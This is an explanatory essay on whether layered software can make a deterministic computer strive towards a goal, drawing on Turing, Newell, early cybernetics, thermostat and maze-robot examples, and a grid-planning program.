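# Can layered software make a mechanical computer strive towards a goal?

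## The claim, its premises and the senses of "striving"

Whether a computer can strive towards a goal is a question in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of computer science. It arises because people describe the same machine in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. When a computer plays chess, its circuits and memory contents determine every step, and a patient engineer could account for each one without mentioning chess. The human opponent says that the program is trying to win, and predicts its moves fairly well by assuming so.

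One view is that a computer can be mechanical and still strive towards a goal, because programmers can stack layers of software on parts that pursue nothing until the whole machine pursues something. Some critics reply that the upper layers are only a convenient way of talking, others that the goal is really the programmer's, and others that a machine cannot strive if nothing matters to it. Much of the disagreement arises because people use each of the words "computer", "goal" and "striving" in more than one way.

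### Machines, programs and layers

A mechanical computer, in the broad sense needed here, is any machine whose next physical state follows by fixed rules from its present state and its input. The phrase usually refers to machines made of gears and levers, but this definition also covers those made of relays or chips. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, illustrated the point with the Analytical Engine, a computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, which would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards. Turing argued that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, so the electricity in modern ones "cannot be of theoretical importance".

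His smallest example of such a machine is a wheel with three positions. It clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and in one of the positions a lamp lights. A table with six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever setting, covers everything the wheel can do. If s is the state, i the input and f the table, then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)).

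Such a process is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The computer then running at Manchester also fitted this description, though Turing put the number of its possible states at about 2 to the power of 165,000, too many for anyone to list in a table.

Real machines depart from the formula in two ways, and neither changes much. Their parts move continuously, so a switch passes through positions between on and off, but engineers can nearly always ignore these. Some computers also include a random element. Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from a deterministic one that takes its choices from the digits of pi. If a deterministic machine cannot strive, it is hard to see how adding randomness would enable it to.

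A program is a list of instructions that the machine holds in its store as numbers. In Turing's example, the number 6809430217 makes the machine add the contents of position 6809 to those of position 4302 and put the result in position 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions make the machine jump to a different instruction if a certain position holds 0, and otherwise carry on. A programmer can use these to make the machine repeat a group of instructions until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a notice in the hall that reminds a boy to call at the cobbler's every morning, and that he destroys on the day he brings his mother's shoes home. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, calls a program running on a computer a "process". A program on paper does nothing, so if anything strives, it is the running process or the machine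 that runs it.

A software layer is a level at which programmers can describe and program a machine without mentioning the level that carries it out. They can write a chess program, for example, without referring to voltages. *The Knowledge Level*, Newell's 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, describes a hierarchy of such levels. The lowest consists of electrons and magnetic domains, followed by currents and voltages, then bits, then symbols and expressions, where programming begins. Each level has two definitions. One refers to no other level, which is why programmers don't need to know about logic circuits. The other constructs every component and law of the level from systems at the level below. Newell regarded neither definition as more fundamental, but thought it essential that both exist and agree.

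Programmers can add more layers within the software, for instance by writing one programming language in another. The hardware at the bottom can also change without affecting the layers above it. Mark Burgess, an associate professor at Oslo College, observed that if engineers replaced transistors with optical switches, the higher levels would operate just as before, though the computer might be faster or heavier.

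### Goals, functions and end states

A marble released on either side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and a nudge only delays it. Few people would say that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom. In *Changing ideologies*, a talk recorded in 1997, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes such as a dropped stone reaching the floor or a red-hot piece of iron cooling to room temperature, because universal laws such as gravitation are enough to produce the end point. He kept the language of goals for processes that depend on a program, by which he meant the genetic program of an organism.

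A function, which is what a thing is for, differs from a goal in another way. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because only something active, such as a behaviour or a process, can have a goal. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps can show that the movement tracks light intensity, so its goal, in the sense at issue, is to keep the light constant. But evolution probably favoured the movement for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

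It is easy to infer a goal from a computer program's function, because programmers name programs after what they are for. Rapaport asks whether the proper form of an algorithm (roughly, a finite procedure made of unambiguous steps) is "Do P" or "In order to accomplish goal G, do P". A person who knows G certainly follows the steps with more understanding. But Rapaport once added two numbers by filling in spreadsheet cells on an assistant's instructions, without knowing that he was adding. He concludes that following the steps blindly is enough to accomplish the task. The same steps can also serve unrelated purposes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, one computer simulates the Six Day War and another plays chess, and their internal workings match step by step.

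The purpose stated in a program's title is poor evidence that the machine has a goal, because the machine would run the same way if someone deleted the title. A goal in the machine itself would have to affect the steps it carries out.

### Three senses of striving

Goal-directed behaviour reaches the same end from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Striving in the weak sense is only this persistent and flexible movement towards an end, as seen from outside. A houseplant strives in this sense when it bends back towards the window each time someone turns the pot.

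In the middle sense, an internal state that represents the goal and selects the means must also cause the behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner with a stored map is an example. It stores the position of its charging dock, plans a route back, and plans another when it runs into a chair.

Striving in the strong sense also requires that reaching the goal matter to the system itself. A thirsty walker looking for a stream meets this condition because she will be worse off, and will feel it, if she finds none.

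Two small programs illustrate the difference between the weak and middle senses. Each moves a counter on a grid of squares. The reflex machine follows a single rule, "move right if you can, otherwise up", and stores no goal. The planning machine stores the position of a goal square, searches for a route to it, follows the route, and searches again when something blocks the way. If the goal is the top right-hand corner and the grid is otherwise empty, both programs reach it from every starting square, even after someone pushes the counter off course. But if there are walls to the right of one square and above it, the reflex machine gets permanently stuck when it enters that square, while the planning machine backs out and goes round. The reflex machine therefore strives in the weak sense on an empty grid, much less convincingly on a cluttered one, and never in the middle sense.

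Living things can be deceptive in the same way. Okasha cites the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours around obstacles, even losing sight of its prey, as though it had planned its route. Experiments have shown that it instead follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision.

Anyone can check for striving in the weak sense by watching. One reason not to settle for that sense is that the marble also satisfies it, since it reaches a single place from many starting points and returns there after a nudge. The marble has only one way of getting there and will rest against a ridge placed in its path, but that makes its difference from the houseplant a matter of degree. Okasha judges that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone have failed. Besides including the marble, such definitions cannot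 single out one end as *the* goal, and they do not easily cover goals that nothing could reach, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up. He prefers to add an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. The system compares that state with its actual situation and changes the situation to match. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha is cautious about how widely this account applies, and doubts in particular that it fits the growth of a tadpole into a frog.

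### Attributed, derived and possessed goals

The claim that a machine has a goal does not specify where the goal came from or whether it depends on how someone describes the machine.

An attributed goal exists only in an observer's useful description. Someone who says that a river is looking for the sea attributes a goal to it, and may predict its course fairly well that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". A system has a possessed goal whether or not anyone describes it as having one. On the ordinary view, a fox hunting with nobody watching has a goal of this kind. A system has a derived goal only because a maker or user gave it that purpose, as people gave mousetraps the purpose of catching mice.

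By definition, no goal can be both merely attributed and possessed. It is less clear whether a derived goal can also be possessed. The programmer chose the planning machine's goal square, but its number stays in the store and keeps guiding the search even after the programmer has forgotten it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that layered software can make a mechanical computer strive runs as follows.

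1. Each software layer runs wholly on the layer below it, down to deterministic hardware.
2. Some arrangements of layers represent an end, compare ways of reaching it and correct for disturbance.
3. A system with such an organisation, whose organisation causes its behaviour, pursues a goal.
4. Striving requires nothing more.

Premise 1 rules out any extra ingredient at the top layer. It describes how engineers build computers, and Newell's double definition of a level is a more exact version of it. He added that real levels are approximations. Errors at lower levels spread upwards and produce behaviour that the higher level cannot explain. For example, a faulty memory chip may cause a chess program to make a move that chess reasoning cannot explain. Such failures are to be expected if the upper layers depend entirely on the lower ones.

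The planning machine establishes premise 2, provided that the number in its store represents a square. Newell holds that a data structure represents something because of all the procedures that process it. On this account, the stored number represents the corner because the search uses it as the end of the route and the movement instructions take the counter there. Many working programs fail to meet the demand for correction. In a demonstration Rapaport watched, a robot stacking blocks picked up a badly placed block and dropped it. The program went on executing "perfectly" because it had no feedback from the world and proceeded as if each action had succeeded.

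Premise 3 is the step from mechanism to goal. Newell took this step by proposing a knowledge level above the symbols, at which the system is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. One law governs the agent's behaviour: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. He defined a goal as knowledge of a state of affairs, which the agent keeps distinct from its other knowledge as what it "strives to realize". He insisted that computer levels are "not just a point of view", but he offered the knowledge level as a hypothesis that might prove anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". He also thought it described the behaviour of real systems only imperfectly. His address is therefore better as a statement of premise 3 than as a proof of it. Okasha's inner representations lend the premise some support from biology, though his subject is organisms.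 A biologist's essay, excerpted on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), compares organisms with computers directly, arguing that insofar as an organism's purposive action rests on its genetic code, it is "no more nor less purposive" than the action of a suitably programmed computer.

The clause about causes in premise 3 excludes idle representations. If the planning machine stored the number of a goal square but no instruction ever read it, the number would not affect the machine's movements, and neither would a map taped to the case.

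The strength of premise 4 depends on the sense of "striving". In the weak sense, the earlier premises are already more than enough to show that the machine strives. In the middle sense, premise 4 is close to true by definition. In the strong sense, it is the bold claim that a system organised in this way needs nothing further for the outcome to matter to it. A reader can accept the first three premises, grant that the planning machine strives in the middle sense, and still reject premise 4 in the strong sense.

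None of the main objections applies to premise 1. The objection that software layers cause nothing, because the hardware already does everything, applies to the clause about causes in premise 3. The objection that a goal is only an observer's description applies to premises 2 and 3, because it implies that "represents" and "pursues" are ways of interpreting the machine. The objection that the goal belongs to the programmer applies to premise 3, because it implies that the machine has at most a derived goal. The objection that nothing is at stake for the machine applies to premise 4.

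## Goal-seeking by feedback

A machine doesn't need a program or a stored map to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Thermostats, steam-engine governors and homing torpedoes detect a deviation from some condition and act to reduce it. Engineers call this control by negative feedback, and in the 1940s three scientists argued that purpose in both machines and animals is this kind of control.

### Purpose seen from outside

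In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. They took a behaviouristic approach, looking only at what an object does to its surroundings (its output) and which outside events alter it (its input), and leaving aside its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers almost everything, they narrowed it by dividing behaviour into two classes, then dividing one of those classes in two, and so on.

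| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo. Random: a roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on | With: a machine that follows a moving light. Without: a frog snapping at a fly |
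| Predictive or not | Whether the object heads for where its target will be | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse. Not: an amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards such a goal. The paper acknowledges that this wording is vague, but defends the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow without being chosen. The paper treats this as a physiological fact.

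"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is built for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives". A gun serves its user's purposes, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it corrects its own course towards the target, and the paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

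That phrase fits awkwardly with a method that ignores what is inside the object. But an observer can test for feedback without opening the torpedo, by moving the target and watching whether the torpedo turns. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. They argued that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. The torpedo's rudder turns because of the present error, not because of the future collision. If they were right, premise 1 of the argument for striving machines, that everything runs on deterministic hardware, does not rule out purpose.

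### A thermostat in numbers

In this example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius controls the boiler that heats a room. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, because one metal expands more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a contact that switches the boiler on. The dial sets how far the strip must bend. The error is the set temperature minus the measured temperature T, or 20 − T. The contact closes when the error rises to +0.5 and opens when it falls to −0.5, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds.

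Suppose also that it is 5 degrees outside, that the boiler adds 0.4 degrees a minute while it runs, and that each minute the room loses a fraction k of the difference between its temperature and the temperature outside. The change in T over one minute is then

0.4u − k(T − 5),

where u is 1 if the boiler is on and 0 if it is off. With the window shut, let k be 0.01. Near 20 degrees the room loses about 0.15 degrees a minute, so it cools from 20.5 to 19.5 in roughly seven minutes. The boiler then starts, the room gains 0.25 degrees a minute, and after four minutes it is back at 20.5. The boiler runs for about three-eighths of the time.

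Now someone opens the window, and k doubles to 0.02. The room cools by a degree in just over three minutes and takes ten to warm up again. Its temperature stays between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, but the boiler now runs for three-quarters of the time. The thermostat cannot detect the window and responds only to the temperature of its strip. A timer that ran the boiler for three-eighths of the time would also keep the room at about 20 degrees with the window shut, but with the window open the room would cool towards 12.5.

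Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, generalised the point: "Control systems control what they sense". They vary their output to keep the sensed quantity steady. Someone who watched only the boiler would see it change with every draught and could easily miss that anything was staying constant.

A thermostat cannot correct for every loss of heat. If the temperature outside drops to −5 degrees while the window is open, a room at 20 degrees loses 0.5 degrees a minute, which is more than the boiler can replace. The boiler then runs continuously and the room settles at 15 degrees.

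Feedback can also drive a machine further from its goal. Suppose a steering mechanism corrects its course at each step by g times the current error, so the next error is (1 − g) times the current one. If g is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If g is 2.5, the error becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the machine overshoots by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-following machine that overshoots in this way. They compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum (a part of the brain), whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

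### The thermostat and the ball in the bowl

Later philosophers described goal-directed behaviour by two features, plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both without using the word "goal". A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

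The thermostat has both features. It brings the room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 12, by running the boiler, or at 26, by leaving the boiler off. When someone opens the window, it compensates. But a ball in a bowl seems to have both features too. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that this problem is pervasive, because almost anything that settles into an equilibrium counts as having both.

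The 1943 classification first separates active behaviour from passive. It excludes the ball as passive, because all the energy with which the ball rolls back comes from the push that displaced it. But it also excludes a vulture soaring towards a carcass, because a soaring bird draws on the energy of the air. Whether a thing supplies its own energy therefore seems to be the wrong test of whether it seeks a goal.

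The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to distinguish goal-directed systems by their complexity, proposing that independent variables must govern them. Bedau replies with a series of pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so two independent forces bring it back to rest. Neither has a goal, any more than an ordinary pendulum does.

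Nagel's later version required that the system's own construction, and not the laws of nature alone, balance disturbances with corrections. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If an engineer disconnects it, any spread of the arms is possible at any engine speed. But Bedau points out that shattering the bowl has the same effect on the ball, since nothing then returns it to its place. Bedau's conclusion that no value-free account can solve the problem resembles the philosopher Hans Jonas's complaint that cybernetic machines need nothing.

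The two devices differ more plainly in how they are built. The thermostat has a separate part, the dial, that sets the temperature to be reached. If someone turns it from 20 to 18, the same strip, wiring and boiler bring the room to 18. The bowl has no such part. To make the ball come to rest somewhere else, someone has to tilt or reshape the bowl itself, which is also what pushes the ball back. This difference is a reason to doubt that behaviour alone could settle whether a device has a goal, though it doesn't prove that the thermostat has one in any rich sense.

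### The exchange of 1950

By the end of the 1940s, Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the 1943 paper seem much more important than it had at first. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published a criticism of it by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, along with a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor.

Part of the criticism concerned definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also pointed out that the three scientists had never defined "correlation". The word ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. If a goal requires nothing more, the definition excludes very little. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a tree would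 count as reaching a goal, because it ends up in a definite relation to the tree.

He also doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, people say that a thermostat's goal is a warm room because that is what they bought it for, but they could equally describe it as keeping a metal strip at a certain curvature.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, and that he had weakened his case by never saying what he himself meant by purpose. They also separated a machine's goal from its designer's intention. In an example that Tugby takes from the reply, someone designs a weapon that, contrary to the designer's intentions, has a mechanism directed at killing innocent people. If that is possible, an observer cannot infer a machine's goal simply from what its maker wanted.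 This answers part of Taylor's worry, but leaves open how else the observer should choose between descriptions.

In his rejoinder Taylor granted that the cyberneticians had removed some of the difficulties, but denied that his failure to give his own account of purpose had weakened the rest. He then gave one, based on belief and desire. He observed that an agent doesn't have to watch its own behaviour to find out what its purpose is. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry had put forward nearly the same thesis as the cyberneticians, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

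Taylor's account fits human purposes better than the 1943 definition does. But he uses "belief" broadly enough to include unconscious beliefs, so he cannot exclude machines merely because they are not conscious. He needs another reason to deny that a thermostat has beliefs, and philosophers still dispute whether it does.

### Goals that do not exist and goals that compete

Two problems have proved harder to answer than the complaints about wording. One arises when the thing sought is not there. People look for keys that they left in a taxi, and expeditions have searched for cities that never existed. Under the 1943 definition, the goal is a relation to another object or event, and the behaviour depends on "signals from the goal". A city that never existed sends no signals, and no one can stand in a spatial relation to it. Yet the explorers were plainly looking for something, as is the salmon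 whose home stream has dried up.

The thermostat on the freezing day suggests why "signals from the goal" is a poor description of even the simplest feedback device. The room is at 15 degrees and will not get any warmer, but the thermostat still registers an error of 5 because its dial is set to 20. Nothing in the room is at 20 degrees. The signal comes from the present state of affairs, and the device compares it with a standard of its own.

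Engineers call this standard the reference signal. Powers thought that a diagram in Wiener's book had misled a generation of life scientists about it. Wiener had drawn the reference signal as an arrow entering the system from outside and labelled it "input". This is the convention in engineering, where people set the dials of their machines. Psychologists then mistook the arrow for a stimulus to the senses. Powers argued that an organism's reference signal is set by processes inside it, and he identified this signal with the organism's purpose.

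The other problem is that the same behaviour often fits several goals. Tugby discusses a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who published on teleology in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Since the cat catches nothing, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse.

The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. This helps with missing objects as well, because it no longer matters whether the mouse exists. But Tugby collects counterexamples to it:

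- Suppose that the owner would offer the cat some salmon at the very moment a mouse came out. The cat would then ignore the mouse, though it had been waiting for one until then.
- The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it was not crouching there for cream.
- A bird of prey that always misjudges its strike, and wounds its prey without killing it, would go on wounding prey in all sorts of circumstances. Its goal is still to kill.

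It is hard to repair the analysis by adding that the animal would succeed if no obstacle interfered, because there are indefinitely many obstacles to list, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents success makes the claim trivially true. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that every such analysis must fail, but he uses these difficulties to motivate the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that cannot be reduced to facts about what they would do.

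With machines, experiments can rule out some of the rival goals. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the boiler stays off while the room gets cold, so the device keeps the temperature of its strip constant, not that of the room. The two normally rise and fall together because the installer put the strip where they would. But the candle test can't show whether the device regulates the strip's temperature or its curvature, because one determines the other. The test doesn't help with faulty devices either. A thermostat that is set to 20 degrees but reads two degrees too low will keep the room at 22 despite draughts, and judged by its behaviour alone, its goal is 22 degrees.

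Both problems become easier if, as Okasha proposed, the goal depends on an internal state that represents it. The explorers have an idea of the city, and whatever in the cat represents mice makes its crouching a hunt for mice, whether or not a mouse or a bowl of cream appears. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations. This is a reason not to require representation for all goal-directedness, but a much weaker reason not to use it to distinguish striving in the middle sense.

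Feedback alone is enough for striving in the weak sense. A thermostat goes slightly further because its dial sets the goal independently of the room, but it has only one means of reaching that goal, which is switching a boiler on or off. The planning machine goes further still because it searches for a route. If its stored number refers to a square beyond the edge of the grid, the search fails, but the number still determines what the machine was searching for.

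### Shannon's mouse

In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that falls between the thermostat and the planning machine. It had a mouse that found its way through a maze of 25 squares with movable walls. The mouse carried a magnet, and a motor-driven electromagnet under the floor pulled it along. The controller was a set of telephone relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes.

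On its first run, the mouse found the cheese, an electrical contact, by trial and error. When it hit a wall, the circuit brought it back and sent it in another direction. The relays recorded the direction in which the mouse last left each square. Two relays per square were enough, because two on-off switches have four combined settings, one for each direction. On the next run, the mouse followed the recorded directions to the cheese without a wrong turn. If Shannon put it down in a part of the maze it had not visited, it explored until it reached a familiar square and then followed the recorded directions from there. If he moved a wall into its path, it searched again and recorded new directions.

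The mouse is therefore plastic and persistent, and unlike the torpedo, it can also cope with an absent object. If someone removes the cheese after the first run, the recorded directions still take the mouse to the square where the cheese was, although nothing there affects it any longer. The mouse's past contact with the cheese now guides it, by way of the relay settings.

The relays hold a direction for each square, and these together lead to the cheese, but none of the relays represents the cheese or its location. If someone moves the cheese to another corner, the old directions are useless and the mouse has to explore again. The planning machine needs only a new number in its store, and its search can then work out a route it has never taken. Shannon could not have made that change by altering a number, because the mouse's way of searching was wired into its relays.

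## What layers of software add

The planning machine's advantage over Shannon's mouse comes from the layers of software its builders added on top of the switches. Building the machine from the bottom up shows this most easily, because each layer lets an engineer express things that the layer below has no terms for.

### From switches to a search

The machine moves on a five-by-five grid. Squares are written as (column, row), so (1,1) is bottom left and (5,5) is top right. The machine starts at (1,1), its goal is (5,5), and walls occupy (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3).

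A switch is either open or closed, and a gear with two positions would serve as well. If two switches sit one after the other on a wire, current flows only when both are closed, which makes an AND gate. If they sit side by side, current flows when either is closed, which makes an OR gate. A relay that opens a contact when current reaches it makes a NOT gate. Gates can express a condition on several switches at once, which a single switch cannot. They can test, for instance, whether two bits (binary digits) agree, meaning both are on or both are off. A number from 1 to 5 takes three bits, and a square, given by two such numbers, takes six. Six comparisons joined by AND therefore make a circuit that switches on only when the machine is on its goal square. Gates connected in a loop can also hold a bit after the signal that set it has gone, which gives the machine its store.

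Builders have to arrange one level of a computer in a special way before the next level exists. The amplifier in an old radio, for example, has voltages but no bits. Newell pointed out that nobody can abstract a logic circuit from an arbitrary electronic circuit, although anyone can consider an object's mass and ignore its appearance.

Stored instructions let a machine carry out operations in order and repeat them. A comparing circuit can detect that two numbers differ, but the machine needs instructions to fetch a third number and try again. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the instruction set, the list of operations a processor can carry out, as a stable contract between hardware and software.

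A programming language adds names, so a programmer can write "if column equals goal column" without knowing where in the store either number is. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes a modern stack in which compilers translate such lines into machine instructions. The programmer's line might become instructions to fetch the first number, subtract the second, and jump if the result is 0.

The language has numbers and lists but no squares, so the programmer sets aside 25 entries, one for each square, with 1 for a wall and 0 for a free square. Two more numbers hold the machine's position, and another two hold the goal's. This map can record facts about squares the machine is not on, such as that (2,3) is a wall. Nothing marks the last two numbers as a goal except the way the next layer uses them.

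That layer is the search, which works outwards from the goal. It writes 0 on the goal square, 1 on every free square next to it, 2 on every unnumbered free square next to a 1, and so on until it reaches the machine. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, because it numbers all the squares at one distance before any at the next. Each number is the length of the shortest route from that square to the goal, so the machine follows a shortest route if it always steps to a neighbour with a lower number. The numbers can show that a route of eight moves exists before the machine has made any of them.

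The top layer is a loop that moves the machine and corrects its course, which a search alone does not do. The machine takes one step, reads the grid again through a camera above it, updates the map, and searches again if something has blocked the route. It repeats this until its position matches the goal. Rapaport's block-stacking robot followed a plan without such a loop, and carried on after dropping a block.

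### Two machines and a new wall

The search writes 8 on (1,1), so the shortest route takes eight moves. There are five routes of that length. They all go up the first column to (1,4), then make four moves right and one up in some order. If the program moves right whenever two steps are equally good, it goes along the fourth row to (5,4) and then up to (5,5). The reflex machine, whose only rule is "move right if you can, otherwise up", takes the same route because the three walls keep it in the first column as far as (1,4), after which it moves right to the edge and then up. An observer who saw only this run could not tell the two machines apart.

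Both machines run again. After five moves, when each is at (3,4), someone puts walls on (4,4) and (4,5). The table gives the number the search computes for each square. Where the new walls change a number, the old number comes before the new one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 4 → 8 | 3 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 1 → wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 4 | 5 → 7 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 5 | 2 → wall | 1 |
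| Row 3 | 6 → 8 | wall | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 → 9 | wall | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 8 → 10 | wall | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The number on the planning machine's square has gone from 3 to 5. The only neighbour with a lower number is (3,3), so the machine steps down, away from the row it has to reach, and continues through (4,3), (5,3) and (5,4) to (5,5). The detour takes five moves and the whole journey ten. The number on (1,1) is now also 10, so a machine given the positions of all the walls at the start could not have reached (5,5) in fewer moves.

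The reflex machine cannot go right from (3,4), so it goes up to (3,5). It can go neither right nor up from there, so it stays there.

How well the planning machine does depends on its map. If it had no camera and could detect walls only by bumping into them, it would bump into the wall at (4,4) first, go up to (3,5) to get round it, bump into another wall at (4,5) and come back. It would still arrive, but after twelve moves.

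The machines differ even more when the goal changes. Suppose someone removes the two new walls, puts both machines back at (1,1) and changes the planning machine's stored goal to (5,1). This changes one bit of the row number, from 101 to 001 in binary. The planning machine makes the same first seven moves as before, to (5,4), then goes down instead of up and reaches (5,1) after ten moves. The reflex machine goes to (5,5) again because it has no stored goal to change. A programmer would have to give it a new rule, and the obvious one, "move right if you can, otherwise down", would leave it stuck at (1,1). We would ordinarily say that the changed bit caused the planning machine to go down, though some philosophers would say that only the voltages did.

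### The knowledge level

Someone who knew where the walls and the goal were could have predicted the detour without knowing how the search worked. They would have worked out which move was needed to reach the goal and expected the machine to make it. Newell's knowledge level, which describes an agent as selecting the actions it knows will lead to its goals, is meant for predictions like this.

Newell admitted that the knowledge level differs from the others in several ways. The behaviour of a circuit or program depends on how its parts fit together, but an agent at the knowledge level has almost no structure, and only the content of its knowledge and goals matters. Its knowledge corresponds to the map, stored as a list of 0s and 1s, together with the processes that draw conclusions from it, rather than to any object in the store. Newell therefore defined knowledge by its role, as whatever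 an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the law about selecting actions predicts the agent's behaviour.

The knowledge level also leaves some behaviour undetermined. At (1,4) on the original grid, moving right and moving up both lie on a shortest route, and under Newell's rule both are acceptable. The machine goes right because of a preference in its program, which the knowledge level does not describe.

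Multiple goals make these gaps wider. Suppose the machine has to visit both (5,5) and (5,1). At (3,3), a step to the right brings it closer to both, and Newell thought an agent should prefer actions that serve two goals at once. But at (5,3), the two goals require opposite moves. Newell compared such dilemmas to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open, knowing that one hides a tiger and the other a rival whom he would marry. We could not use a model of everything she knows to work out which door she chose.

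An agent's knowledge, as Newell defines it, can also exceed what its program can work out. He held that an agent knows whatever follows from the facts it knows, so a machine that knows where the walls are knows every route. Suppose the programmer makes the search stop once it has written a 4, and the machine starts at (3,4) with all five walls in place. The map implies a five-move route, so the knowledge level predicts a step down. But the search never reaches the machine's square, so the machine doesn't move. Newell accepted that his level was often a poor approximation, and relied on the program level to explain such failures.

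The knowledge level also differs from the layers below it in that nobody writes it separately. Programmers have to write the map, the search and the loop, and if Newell is right, the machine has a knowledge level once the finished program behaves roughly as his law requires.

### A louse and its designer

A machine can also behave sensibly because someone else has done the reasoning for it. The computer scientist Robert Kowalski illustrates this with a wood louse in *The Meaning of Life*, a chapter of a book about using logic to achieve goals. At first the louse goes forward if the way is clear, turns right at an obstacle and stops when it is tired. It never eats or mates, so it is heading for extinction. An imaginary designer then starts again with two goals for the louse, to live as long as possible and to have as many children as possible.

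The designer reasons backwards from these goals because the louse is not intelligent enough to use them itself. To stay alive, the louse must look for food when it is hungry and eat what it finds. To look for anything, it must go forward when the way is clear, stop when it reaches what it wants, and turn right at any other obstacle. Combining these steps gives rules such as "when hungry, turn right if the obstacle ahead isn't food". Hunger and the desire for a mate can conflict, so the designer also sets priorities in advance, with defence first and rest last.

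The finished rules refer to hunger, food and mates but not survival. The louse needs no memory to follow them, and a builder could wire them directly into its body. Kowalski makes a similar point about thermostats. An engineer can specify one in symbolic rules that compare the current temperature with a target, but nobody would conclude that the device itself manipulates symbols.

The reflex machine is in the same position as the louse, though its designer put less work into it. For one goal and one arrangement of walls, a list with one move for each free square would get it to the goal from every square that has a route there. But the planning machine can handle any goal and any arrangement of walls, and it works out only the case that arises. To match it with a list, the designer would need an entry for every combination of 25 positions, 25 goals and 2^25 arrangements of walls, which is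 about 21 billion entries.

Kowalski says that people can step back from their instincts and reflect on their goals, as though each person were both the louse and its designer. The planning machine combines the two roles on a small scale. Its search works out the steps, as the designer would, and its movement routine follows them as blindly as the louse follows its rules.

### Goals written down and goals learned

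In the planning machine, a programmer wrote the goal into the store as data. A machine can also acquire a goal by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its own numbers to favour the actions that led to reward.

A simple learner for the original grid, with its three walls, stores four numbers for each free square, one for each direction, all starting at 0. It stores no map and no goal square. It receives a reward of 1 for entering (5,5), which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. After each move, it adjusts that move's number halfway towards a target, which is the reward plus 0.9 times the highest number for the square it has just entered.

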